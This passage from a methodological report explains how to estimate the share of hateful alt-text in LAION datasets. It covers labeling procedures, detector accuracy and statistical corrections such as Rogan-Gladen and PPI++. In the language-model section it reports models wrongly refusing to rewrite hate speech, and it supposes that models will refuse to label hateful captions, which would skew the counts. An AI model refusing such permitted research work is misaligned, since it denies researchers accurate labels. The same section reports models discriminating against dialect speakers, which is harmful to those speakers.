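The meaning of a word can also depend on the country. Tonneau and colleagues note in their survey that a short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a slur in Britain. Alt-text rarely identifies its author, although the image's web address sometimes suggests where the text came from.

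Keyword spam often contains no sentence to interpret. For example, a caption might list an ethnic group, a sex act and the word "free". The written rules could count such a list as hateful only if it contains a slur or links a group to a degrading term.

A caption that is harmless alone can be hateful beside its image. "Our new neighbours" is innocuous under a family photograph but not under a picture of rats wearing headscarves. The LAION audit also found the reverse, with captions about sexual violence beside inoffensive pictures. The auditor therefore has to choose between a rate for texts and a rate for image-text pairs. The text rate is more practical as the main result because it covers rows whose image links are dead. Labelers could estimate the pair rate separately from a smaller sample.

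### How often people agree

Three people labeled each of 240,000 tweets in HateDay, a dataset by Tonneau and colleagues. They first practiced on batches of 100 posts until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the main task, all three chose the same label for 93.4% of tweets, two agreed on a further 6.4%, and all three differed on 0.2%.

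These figures don't show that labelers agreed on which tweets were hateful, because most tweets are plainly harmless. Labelers disagreed on 6.6% of tweets, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. They could have agreed on nearly every harmless tweet and still disagreed on most of the hateful ones.

Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two labelers, makes this problem visible. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

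κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two people each mark 10 of 1,000 captions as hateful, but only 5 are on both lists. They agree on 990 captions, or 99%. Chance alone would give 98.02%, so kappa is only about 0.49. An audit should therefore report kappa or the overlap between the two lists, as well as the percentage agreement.

### Detectors on a day of Twitter

HateDay is the closest published precedent for an alt-text sample with trusted labels. Tonneau and colleagues started from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, removed retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking Twitter populations. They used the labels on these tweets to measure how common hate was and to test existing detectors.

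Their measure of performance, average precision, starts by ranking tweets from the highest score to the lowest. It then averages the precision at each point in the list where a hateful tweet appears. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the hate rate itself. The table gives the results for samples with a stated hate rate:

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision of best detector |
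|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| English, all countries | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

The paper also gives a count of 430 hateful tweets for India, which would be 2.15%. For the other languages, the best results were 37.7% in French, 34.1% in Spanish, 14.5% in Portuguese, 10.2% in Arabic and 6.5% in Turkish. None of the best-performing detectors reached both a precision and a sensitivity above 50% at any threshold in any sample.

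Among the models tested, pysentimiento's English model had an average precision of 38.2% on existing research datasets but only 9.0% (±3.9 points) on HateDay's English tweets. Part of this drop occurs because precision falls when hateful text is rarer. The model still did about 20 times better than a random ranking, so it is useful for choosing which captions to label. It is much weaker for counting hateful captions, and these results are for tweets, the kind of text it was built for.

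Offensive tweets caused many of the errors, making up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. The hateful tweets that detectors missed were disproportionately about politics or gender, and labelers were more likely to have disagreed about them than about other hateful tweets.

### Language models as labelers

Tonneau and colleagues also tried two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, which scored 4.6% and 3.5% on the English tweets. They asked the models whether a post was "hateful" or "non-hateful" and gave no definition. These results are weak evidence of how current models, which are far larger, or models given a written policy would perform.

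Google tested larger models, though these are also old by now, in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). The study used 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged, with 10,000 violations of each of four policies and 10,000 comments that broke no rule. With the best prompt, a PaLM 2 model's labels matched the reviewers' judgments on 91.1% of the comments in the hate speech test, half of which were violations.

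The same accuracy would be too low for counting rare hate. If the model were right 91.1% of the time on both hateful and harmless captions, then among 100,000 captions with 300 hateful ones, it would correctly flag 273 and wrongly flag about 8,900. To keep wrong flags from outnumbering correct ones, it would have to mislabel fewer than one harmless caption in 365. Random captions are probably easier to classify than comments that reached a reviewer, and current models are better, but a test on equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts cannot show whether a model's error rate is that low.

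Refusals are another source of error. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that decline to rewrite hate speech in milder language. The researchers used another model, Phi-4, to find unjustified refusals and checked it on 200 outputs, half of them flagged. Phi-4 agreed with the human consensus on 87.0% (kappa 0.740), while the human labelers agreed with each other on 94.5% (kappa 0.878). Phi-4 was labeling refusals rather than hate, so the figures don't measure how well it would label captions.

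A model may refuse to label some captions, and it will probably refuse hateful ones more often than harmless ones. If a sample of 20,000 captions contained 60 hateful ones and the model refused to label 20 of those, treating refusals as harmless would lower the estimated rate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Dropping the refused captions from the sample would have almost the same effect, so a person should label them.

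Models may also judge dialects unfairly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compares sentences in seven regional dialects with their standard German equivalents. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and showed the same bias when making decisions about them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model compares texts directly, which is a reason to present captions one at a time. Neither paper tests hate labels, but an auditor could write the same caption in standard English and in dialect and check whether the model labels both the same way.

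People disagree about what is hateful, which limits how closely a model can match their labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which tests 17 models on Bangla hate speech, has 55 people from different cultural backgrounds label 100 examples under the same definitions, and uses their agreement to estimate the most consistency to expect. Auditors of alt-text could do the same before deciding how much error to accept from a model.

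### A labeling procedure

These results suggest a procedure for an alt-text audit:

1. The auditor writes the rules before drawing the sample, with examples for each hard case, and publishes them with the results. If practice rounds reveal a gap in the rules, the auditor fixes it before the main task begins.
2. Two people label each caption without seeing its classifier score or each other's answer, and a third breaks ties. If the first two agree, a third vote could not change the majority. At HateDay's rate of disagreement, about 4.5% of captions would need a tiebreaker, so 20,000 captions would take about 40,900 labels instead of 60,000.
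3. Experts prepare a gold set that includes both ordinary captions and hard cases, and the auditor tests every labeler on it. It needs plenty of hateful captions. If a labeler finds 85 out of 100, the 95% interval for their sensitivity still runs from 77% to 91%.
4. If a language model does most of the labeling, people check a random part of its work without seeing its answers. Thomas and colleagues warn that a model's suggestions may sway reviewers. The check has to include captions that the model labeled harmless, and it should continue throughout the audit, as Pinterest's does.
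5. Labelers may choose "uncertain" when the rules give no answer or the text lacks context. The auditor reports these captions separately. With 50 hateful and 20 uncertain captions in a simple random sample of 20,000, the rate is 0.25% if none of the uncertain ones are hateful and 0.35% if all are.

In a stratified sample, labeling errors in the low-score group distort the estimate most. In the earlier example with 20,000 labels, this group had 17,905 labeled captions, of which about nine were hateful. Wrongly labeling nine harmless captions as hateful, or about one in 2,000, would raise the estimate for the whole dataset from 0.25% to 0.30%. Experts should therefore recheck every caption in this group that someone marks as hateful, along with a random selection of the others to find hateful captions that were missed.

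The procedure also has to protect the labelers. Tonneau and colleagues told theirs what the work involved and let them stop at any time. An auditor could also limit daily hours and mix high-scoring captions with ordinary ones, so that nobody spends a whole shift reading violent pornographic text. Labelers should work from the text alone unless the task requires the image. The original LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material, so labelers should not open image links without safeguards.

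### One label or the disagreement behind it

A strong practical reason to use the majority label is that it reduces false alarms. If 0.3% of a dataset's captions were hateful and three labelers each wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, independently of one another, a single labeler's false alarms would outnumber the hateful captions by more than three to one. A majority of the three would wrongly flag only about 0.03% of harmless captions. The majority label also makes sense in principle, because when everyone works from the same written rule, a dissenting label may simply be a mistake. HateDay follows this approach, with detailed guidelines that labelers must apply regardless of their own views.

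A majority vote only removes errors that labelers make independently. Three Americans might all miss an insult about caste, a form of hate that HateDay found only in its Indian sample. The majority rate also doesn't show how many decisions were close. Suppose that in a sample of 20,000 captions, all three labelers mark 40 as hateful, exactly two mark another 30, and only one marks another 50. The majority rate is 0.35%, but it would be 0.20% if the rule required all three labelers to agree and 0.60% if one were enough.

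The majority rate is still the best main result, because readers need one figure based on a clear rule. The auditor should publish the other two rates alongside it, and release the individual labels so that others can apply a different rule. Estimating the other two rates requires some extra labeling, because a tiebreaker never sees captions on which the first two labelers agree. A third label for every caption that either of them flagged, and for a random sample of the rest, would be enough to estimate all three rates.

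## Correcting for classifier error

Pysentimiento can score millions of captions with little effort, but each trusted label takes a person's time. Several methods therefore use labels on a small sample to correct the classifier's count for the whole dataset. For content as rare as hateful alt-text, some of these methods give less precise estimates than the labels alone would.

### The Rogan-Gladen formula

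Let p be the prevalence in one dataset, a the apparent prevalence, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The classifier flags a share s of the hateful captions, which make up p of the dataset, and a share f of the harmless ones, which make up the other 1 − p. Therefore

a = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

p = (a − f) / (s − f).

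Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if the classifier flags a larger share of hateful captions than of harmless ones, since otherwise s − f is zero or negative.

The Hate Content Rate of LAION-400M was 0.298%. Nobody appears to have measured pysentimiento's error rates on alt-text, so the rates in this table are assumptions:

| False-positive rate | True rate if sensitivity is 50% | If 70% | If 90% |
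|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60% | 0.43% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.28% | 0.22% |
| 0.2% | 0.20% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 0.298% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.298% would produce the published figure even if the dataset contained no hateful text. If the classifier detects 70% of hateful captions, the true rate is 0.14% when it wrongly flags one harmless caption in 500, and 0.28% when it wrongly flags one in 1,000. The estimate therefore doubles between two classifiers that would both normally be considered excellent.

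The apparent rate can also be too low. Dobi and colleagues show that false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is f/(1 − s + f), where s is the classifier's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. With 70% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, this true rate is about 0.66%. The apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below this level and too low when the true rate is above it.

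### Measuring the false-positive rate

To use the formula, an auditor has to estimate f from labeled captions. Suppose f is 0.2% and the auditor wants to know it to within 0.02 percentage points. The usual sample-size formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.0002²,

or about 190,000 labeled harmless captions. Even then, dividing the error of 0.02 points by s − f leaves the true rate uncertain by about 0.03 points, a fifth of the estimated 0.14%.

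The auditor could use the labels better by ignoring the classifier and counting the hateful captions in a random sample of 190,000. Almost all captions in such a sample are harmless, so the labeling work would be practically the same. The count would give the true rate to within 0.017 percentage points.

The confidence interval also has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this approximate variance:

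[a(1 − a)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)².

N is the number of captions scored, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and hateful captions in the calibration sample, where every caption has both a score and a trusted label. For small samples, they also add one imaginary correct decision and one imaginary mistake to each group.

In the example with a true rate of 0.14%, a random sample of 20,000 captions would contain about 28 hateful ones. If the auditor labels such a sample to correct the count for the 3.2 million captions in the 2023 audit, the 95% margin is ±0.095 points, so the interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.24%. About 86% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, 13% from estimating sensitivity, and less than 1% from the 3.2 million scores. Treating the error rates as exact would give a margin of only ±0.009 points.

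*Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for the same uncertainty in a hypothesis test, which an auditor could use to check whether prevalence is below a fixed limit, such as 0.2%.

Pinterest's engineers plan their checks around harmless items for this reason. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the LAION example, that rate is two thirds of the measured rate, so the count badly needs correcting, but the correction is very imprecise.

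### Negative estimates

If the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the apparent rate, which can easily happen by chance, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Among 2,000 harmless captions, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.2% would wrongly flag about four on average. About one time in five, it would flag six or more, and the estimated false-positive rate would then be at least 0.30%, which is just above the Hate Content Rate.

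A negative estimate means that the calibration sample is too small to separate the hateful captions from the false alarms, not that the dataset contains no hate. The auditor should publish the negative estimate with an interval cut off at zero. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would make the average of repeated estimates too high.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case that no correction of this kind can fix. An automatic check on a food-ordering chatbot flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. With an apparent rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero, or negative if f is above zero. Similarly, pysentimiento could miss nearly all captions in a narrow category, such as antisemitic alt-text, and its flags would then contain almost no information about how common those captions are.

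### Labeling flagged and unflagged captions separately

Instead of estimating f and s, an auditor can use stratified sampling, with flagged and unflagged captions as the two groups. Let v be the classifier's precision and m the share of unflagged captions that are hateful. Then

p = av + (1 − a)m.

In the LAION example, 0.298% of captions are flagged. Of the flagged captions, 33% are hateful, compared with 0.042% of the unflagged ones. The flagged captions contribute 0.298% × 33%, or 0.098 percentage points, to the overall prevalence, and the unflagged ones contribute 99.702% × 0.042%, or 0.042 points, for a total of 0.14%.

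This formula needs far fewer labels because precision is much easier to measure than a tiny false-positive rate. In a random sample of 20,000 captions, the classifier flags only about 60. An auditor who samples flagged and unflagged captions separately can instead label 1,280 flagged and 18,720 unflagged ones, which is close to the best split in this example. The 95% margin for the true rate is then ±0.03 percentage points, about a third of the Rogan-Gladen margin for the same number of labels.

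Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged captions, where labelers would find only about eight hateful ones.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) divides the work similarly. People checked posts that the social network's moderation service had flagged to measure its precision, and a random sample of all posts to find what it had missed. Precision was 75.5% for the labels that human moderators oversee.

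### Adding up calibrated scores

Splitting captions into flagged and unflagged throws away information, since a caption that scores 0.95 is more likely to be hateful than one that scores 0.55. Calibrated counting uses the scores themselves:

1. The auditor labels captions from across the whole range of scores.
2. From these labels, the auditor estimates a function g(x), the probability that a caption with score x is hateful.
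3. The auditor calculates g for every scored caption and takes the average:

p = (1/N) Σ g(xᵢ).

The raw scores cannot take the place of g, because pysentimiento learned from data with far more hate.

Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 captions score above 0.75, and half of those are hateful. Another 148 score between 0.5 and 0.75, and 16% of those are hateful. The remaining 99,702 score lower, and 0.042% of those are hateful. The expected numbers of hateful captions are 75, 24 and 42, for a total of 141, or 0.14%. If g has one value for each band of scores, as here, calibrated counting is the same as labeling each band separately and weighting the results.

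A smooth curve can be more precise than bands, but small errors at the bottom of the scale have large effects on the total. If the curve gave the low-scoring captions a probability of 0.1% instead of 0.042%, the total would rise from 0.14% to 0.20%. Such errors are likely because there are few hateful captions to fit the curve to. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) discusses how logistic regression, a common method for fitting these curves, can give probabilities that are too low on average when positive cases are rare and the sample is small. A common rule of thumb is to have 10 to 20 positive cases for each variable in the model. Labelers would find only about eight hateful captions among the unflagged ones, which is too few even for a curve with one variable.

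### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. The auditor labels a random sample of n captions and uses it to measure how far the classifier's count is off on average. For each sampled caption, let F be 1 if the classifier flags it and Y be 1 if the labelers find it hateful. The estimate is

p = a − (1/n) Σ(Fᵢ − Yᵢ).

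Suppose the classifier flags 60 captions in a sample of 20,000 and the labelers find 28 hateful ones. The classifier's count is then 32 too high, or 0.16% of the sample. Subtracting this from 0.298% gives 0.138%.

PPI overcorrects when most flags are false. If the sample contained 70 flagged captions and 31 hateful ones, the labels alone would give 0.155%, but PPI would give 0.298% − 39/20,000 = 0.103%. PPI subtracts all ten flags above the expected 60, although only about three of them would be on hateful captions.

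PPI++, a later version by Angelopoulos and two co-authors, starts from the labeled sample and adjusts it by a chosen fraction λ:

p = Ȳ + λ(a − F̄).

Ȳ is the share of the labeled sample that is hateful, and F̄ is the share that the classifier flags. If the sample contains too many flagged captions by chance, the second term lowers the estimate. When there are many more scored captions than labeled ones, the best λ is the covariance of Y and F divided by the variance of F. For a yes-or-no classifier this equals v − m, which is 0.33 in the example. The estimate from the unlucky sample is now 0.155% + 0.33 × (0.298% − 0.350%), or 0.138%.

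The gain depends on the correlation r between the flags and the true labels:

r = (s − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))].

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the best version of PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the classifier's flags and the true labels. Here r is about 0.48, because the classifier misses 30% of the hateful captions and two thirds of its flags are wrong. Using the classifier this way reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 23% compared with using a random labeled sample alone. Plain PPI, which in effect sets λ, the weight on the classifier's output, to 1, increases the variance by 72%.

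PPI can also repair a calibrated count. The auditor averages g(x) over all scored captions, then adds the average of Y − g(x) in a random labeled sample. If the curve is wrong, the second term corrects the error on average, provided that the auditor did not fit the curve to the same labels. (One solution is to divide the labels into parts and correct each part with a curve fitted to the others.)

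The table compares the methods for the example with a true rate of 0.14%, 70% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The figures are illustrative and assume perfect labels:

| Method | Standard error with 20,000 labels (points) | Labels needed to match 20,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Counting hateful captions in a random sample | 0.026 | 20,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with a random calibration sample | 0.049 | about 69,000 |
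| PPI | 0.035 | about 35,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.023 | about 15,400 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged captions | 0.015 | about 6,800 |

The last two methods use the same classifier, but separate sampling gains much more from it. Separate sampling lets the auditor label 1,280 flagged captions, whereas the random sample that PPI++ adjusts contains only about 60.

### Tests on language-model judges

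Most recent research on these corrections concerns language models that grade other models' answers. The mathematics is the same, with correct answers in place of hateful captions and the grading model in place of the classifier. The main difference is that correct answers are much more common than hateful captions.

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen estimator on a simulated judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. They varied the true share of correct answers from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 simulations at each setting, each with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. At all but a few settings, intervals based on the raw share of accepted answers almost never contained the true share. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

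They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they used 10% of the human votes as the calibration sample. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven judges tested on the site's data, human votes alone would have given a lower variance than the corrected judge. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected judge to have a lower variance than human labels alone.

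The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a much more accurate classifier when hate is rare. If the true rate is 0.14%, then under Lee and colleagues' condition, a classifier with 70% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.04%, or one false alarm in roughly 2,500 harmless captions, for the correction to outperform a simple random sample.

Lee and colleagues also propose labeling ten correct and ten wrong answers first, then using the results to decide how many more of each the calibration sample should contain. In the LAION example, their rule gives about 27 harmless captions for every hateful one, but minimizing the variance formula directly gives about 69. The rule assumes error rates so low that the apparent rate is close to the true rate, and here the apparent rate is twice the true one. Either way, an auditor can't pick out hateful captions before labeling them, and finding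 28 at random takes about 20,000 labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (January 2026) compared Rogan-Gladen with PPI, PPI++ and two other methods. They simulated datasets of 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80%. PPI++ gave the narrowest valid intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

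They found the same order in real votes on three pairs of models. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. They also proved that in large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. However, their lowest simulated rate, 10%, is about 70 times the rate in the LAION example, and a correction is much more likely to beat the human labels alone at the rates they simulated than at the LAION rate.

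*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) is mainly about bias. Fiedler uses Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or s − f in the notation above. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so any error in the calibration affects the estimate more as J shrinks. PPI++ is less affected because the best λ also shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies more on the labeled sample.

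In a test on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Fiedler had two judges grade the answers and corrected both models' scores with a single calibration. The Rogan-Gladen estimates put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges had been much worse at grading Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (J of 0.38 and 0.53). Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points. An auditor who reuses a calibration on another dataset risks the same error.

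Fiedler rightly recommends reporting J before trusting a correction, but a high J is not enough for rare content. In the LAION example, J is 0.70, higher than any that Fiedler reports for biology or mathematics. Rogan-Gladen still does poorly because its numerator, a − f, is the difference between two similar numbers, 0.298% and 0.2%. An auditor should therefore also report f as a share of a.

A judge's overall accuracy is an even worse guide. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) had eight models grade one another's MMLU-Pro answers, which gave 56 pairs. Rogan-Gladen needed fewer human labels than a random sample in only six pairs, even with an ideal mix of calibration labels and unlimited judging. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its grades would have taken four times as many human labels as a random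 sample. By the same formula, the LAION example would take three times as many.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and both of the judge's error rates together, but only allow error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This accepts some bias in return for less variance. Without strata, they report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other methods. When they also divide the data by the judge's confidence, it is up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. However, a calibration sample would contain so few hateful captions that an auditor would find it hard to check how much bias the limits had added.

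### Errors in the trusted labels

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. If labelers recognize only 80% of the hateful captions, the expected estimate falls from 0.14% to 0.11% with every method in the table.

Such misses are likely when hate is rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe a "prevalence effect": people are more likely to overlook positive cases when positives are rare. In their experiment on a medical labeling platform, 20% of the unlabeled images showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. They varied the share of blasts among the feedback examples with known answers (20% or 50%) and whether people gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. To reduce misses, they recommend adjusting the share of positives in the feedback, asking for probabilities and recalibrating the answers.

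An auditor of alt-text could mix captions known to be hateful into the labelers' ordinary work, to keep the labelers alert and to measure their sensitivity under realistic conditions. The auditor would have to exclude these planted captions from the prevalence estimate.

The easier way to correct for the labelers' own errors is to divide the estimate by their sensitivity and rely on the expert rechecks to leave few false positives. If sensitivity is 85%, with an interval of 77% to 91%, an estimate of 0.14% would become 0.165%, and the corrected rate could be between 0.15% and 0.18% before accounting for sampling error. The auditor could instead apply Rogan-Gladen a second time, but that also requires the labelers' false-positive rate, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000 harmless gold-set captions labeled without a single mistake.

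*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that combines several imperfect labels instead of relying on trusted ones. The method assumes that the labelers' mistakes are independent of one another, given a text's true label and recorded features. According to the paper, models with overlapping training data or a common prompt may break this assumption. Hate-speech detectors probably would, since several of them may flag a harmless book title because it contains a slur. The method would then treat their shared error as evidence that the title is hateful.

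### A recommended estimator

For a single dataset, it is best to label separate random samples of flagged and unflagged captions, or of several score bands, and weight the results by the size of each group. In the LAION-400M example, the auditor could draw 1,280 captions from the roughly 9,500 that pysentimiento flagged in the 2023 audit and 18,720 from the rest of the audit's sample. Labeling them with the procedure described earlier would take about 170 hours at 15 seconds per label.

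Suppose the labelers find 422 hateful captions in the flagged sample and 8 in the unflagged one. The estimated rate is

0.298% × 422/1,280 + 99.702% × 8/18,720 = 0.141%.

Because one group has only eight hateful captions, the auditor should calculate a Wilson interval for each group and measure the distance from the group's estimate to its upper limit. The auditor then multiplies each distance by the group's share of the dataset, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. This gives the distance from the overall estimate to its upper limit. The same steps with the groups' lower limits give the overall lower limit. The overall interval runs from 0.12% to 0.18%. It does not account for the labelers' mistakes, so the auditor should report their measured sensitivity next to it.

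The strongest reason for this choice is that it assumes nothing about how the classifier errs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about PPI and a related method, whose validity comes from how people sample the items to label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) supports it with simulations of another method based on random human checks. The intervals remained valid whether the simulated judges were biased, made strongly correlated errors, or all failed together on about 8% of the items.

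The estimate also cannot be negative. Unlike the Hate Content Rate, it measures the same quantity at every threshold, although the threshold affects the sizes of the two groups and the uncertainty of the estimate. The auditor can also use the same labels to evaluate the classifier. In this example, its precision is 33% and its estimated sensitivity is about 70%, although the sensitivity is uncertain because it depends on the eight hateful captions that the classifier missed.

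If the labels already exist and come from a simple random sample, PPI++ is the better option because the auditor can no longer choose to label more flagged captions. With only a few dozen hateful captions, the estimate of λ is rough, so the auditor should also publish the uncorrected rate from the labels. Rogan-Gladen makes sense mainly when somebody has published only a flagged total and the classifier's false-positive rate is known to be far below the flagged share. Pysentimiento's false-positive rate on alt-text is unknown, so the formula cannot yet be used to estimate from the 0.298% figure how much hateful alt-text LAION-400M contains.

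## Comparing prevalence across dataset versions

The Hate Content Rate is 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, so pysentimiento flags a larger share of the newer dataset. The share that is actually hateful may not have risen, because the classifier's errors may differ between the two datasets. If it did rise, the cause must be how LAION built each version.

### What the rise means after correction

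If pysentimiento has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.2% in both datasets, as in the earlier examples, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives true rates of 0.14% and 0.21%. This 47% rise is about three times the 15% rise in the Hate Content Rate, because false positives add about the same amount to both published figures.

If the error rates are the same in both datasets, sensitivity cancels out of the comparison. With a₁ and a₂ for the two flagged shares and f for the false-positive rate, the relative rise is (a₂ − f)/(a₁ − f) − 1:

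| False-positive rate in both datasets | Rise in the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.2% | 47% |
| 0.25% | 96% |

By this reasoning, the 2023 audit understated the increase. But this conclusion assumes that the false-positive rate was the same in both datasets. If it was 0.2% in LAION-400M and 0.246% in LAION-2B-en, the true rate of hateful alt-text is 0.14% in both, and there was no increase. That difference in false-positive rates is only one extra false positive for every 2,200 harmless captions.

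With s for sensitivity, p for the true rate, and subscripts for the two datasets, the difference between the flagged shares is exactly

a₂ − a₁ = (s₁ − f₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (f₂ − f₁)(1 − p₂) + (s₂ − s₁)p₂.

The first term is the real change, and the other two come from changes in the classifier's errors. Almost all captions are harmless, so p₂ is about 0.002 and 1 − p₂ is close to 1. As a result, a change of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate has the same effect as a change of about five percentage points in sensitivity. In this example, a slightly higher false-positive rate could explain the rise by itself, but better detection could not, because sensitivity would have to exceed 100%.

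### How many labels would settle it

Human labels avoid the classifier's errors, but small differences between rare rates take many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% confidence level, an auditor who uses simple random samples needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labeled captions from each version. If the true rates were 0.298% and 0.344%, n would be about 237,000. With the labeling procedure described earlier, the two samples would take about 4,000 hours. If the true rates were 0.14% and 0.21%, the gap would be wider and about 63,000 captions per version would do. Sampling flagged and unflagged captions separately, in the best proportions, would reduce this to about 21,000 per version, or some 360 hours in total.

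A much smaller study could rule out some explanations first. Labelers could read 500 of the captions that pysentimiento flagged in each version, all of which are in the published 2023 sample. In the example, 33% of the flagged captions in LAION-400M are hateful. The share in LAION-2B-en should be 42% if the error rates are the same in both datasets, or 29% if the whole rise comes from extra false alarms. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four points, small enough to distinguish the two. The study would not show whether the hateful captions that pysentimiento misses have become more common.

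The auditor should shuffle the captions from both versions together and hide from labelers which version each came from. Labelers who finish one version before starting the other may become stricter or more tired, and that change would look like a difference between the datasets. If labelers miss a fifth of the hateful captions in both versions, the relative rise stays the same. If they wrongly mark harmless captions as hateful, the measured relative rise shrinks, as it does with a classifier's false alarms.

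### Reusing labels from another version

It is tempting to label a sample from one version and apply what it shows to the next. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, set out what this requires. In the calibration phase, researchers run a classifier on a base dataset, label a sample of it, and work out how scores and true labels go together. In the extrapolation phase, they run the same classifier on a target dataset without labeling anything there. To get a prevalence for the target, they have to assume that some relationship from the base dataset still holds. There are two main candidates:

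- **A stable calibration curve.** An item with a given score is equally likely to be positive in both datasets. Researchers convert each target score into a probability and take the average.
- **Stable class-conditional densities.** Positive items have the same spread of scores in both datasets, and so do negative items. Researchers look for the mixture of the two spreads that best matches the target's scores.

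With a single threshold, the second assumption amounts to saying that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, which is what Rogan-Gladen needs. The first amounts to saying that precision stays the same, along with the share of unflagged items that are positive. Applied to the LAION example, they give quite different answers:

| What stays the same | True rate in LAION-2B-en | Rise from 0.14% |
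|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 0.21% | 47% |
| Share hateful among flagged and among unflagged captions | 0.16% | 11% |

Wu and Resnick explain the pattern. A stable calibration curve dampens any change in the scores, whereas stable class-conditional densities amplify it.

They tested the consequences on simulated datasets of 20,000 items, with up to 2,000 labels from the base dataset and none from the target. In one simulation, the share of positive items rose from 20% to 60% while each class kept its spread of scores. With a weak classifier, whose scores for the two classes overlapped heavily, the estimate was 61% under the right assumption and 24% under the wrong one, with a 95% interval of 23% to 26% for the wrong estimate.

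In another simulation, the calibration curve was almost flat and the same in both datasets. Items with the highest scores had about a 38% chance of being positive, and items with the lowest about 27%. Scores were much higher in the target dataset than in the base dataset, but the true rate was only 33%, up from 31%. The mixture method estimated 98% because it assumes that higher scores come from a larger share of positive items.

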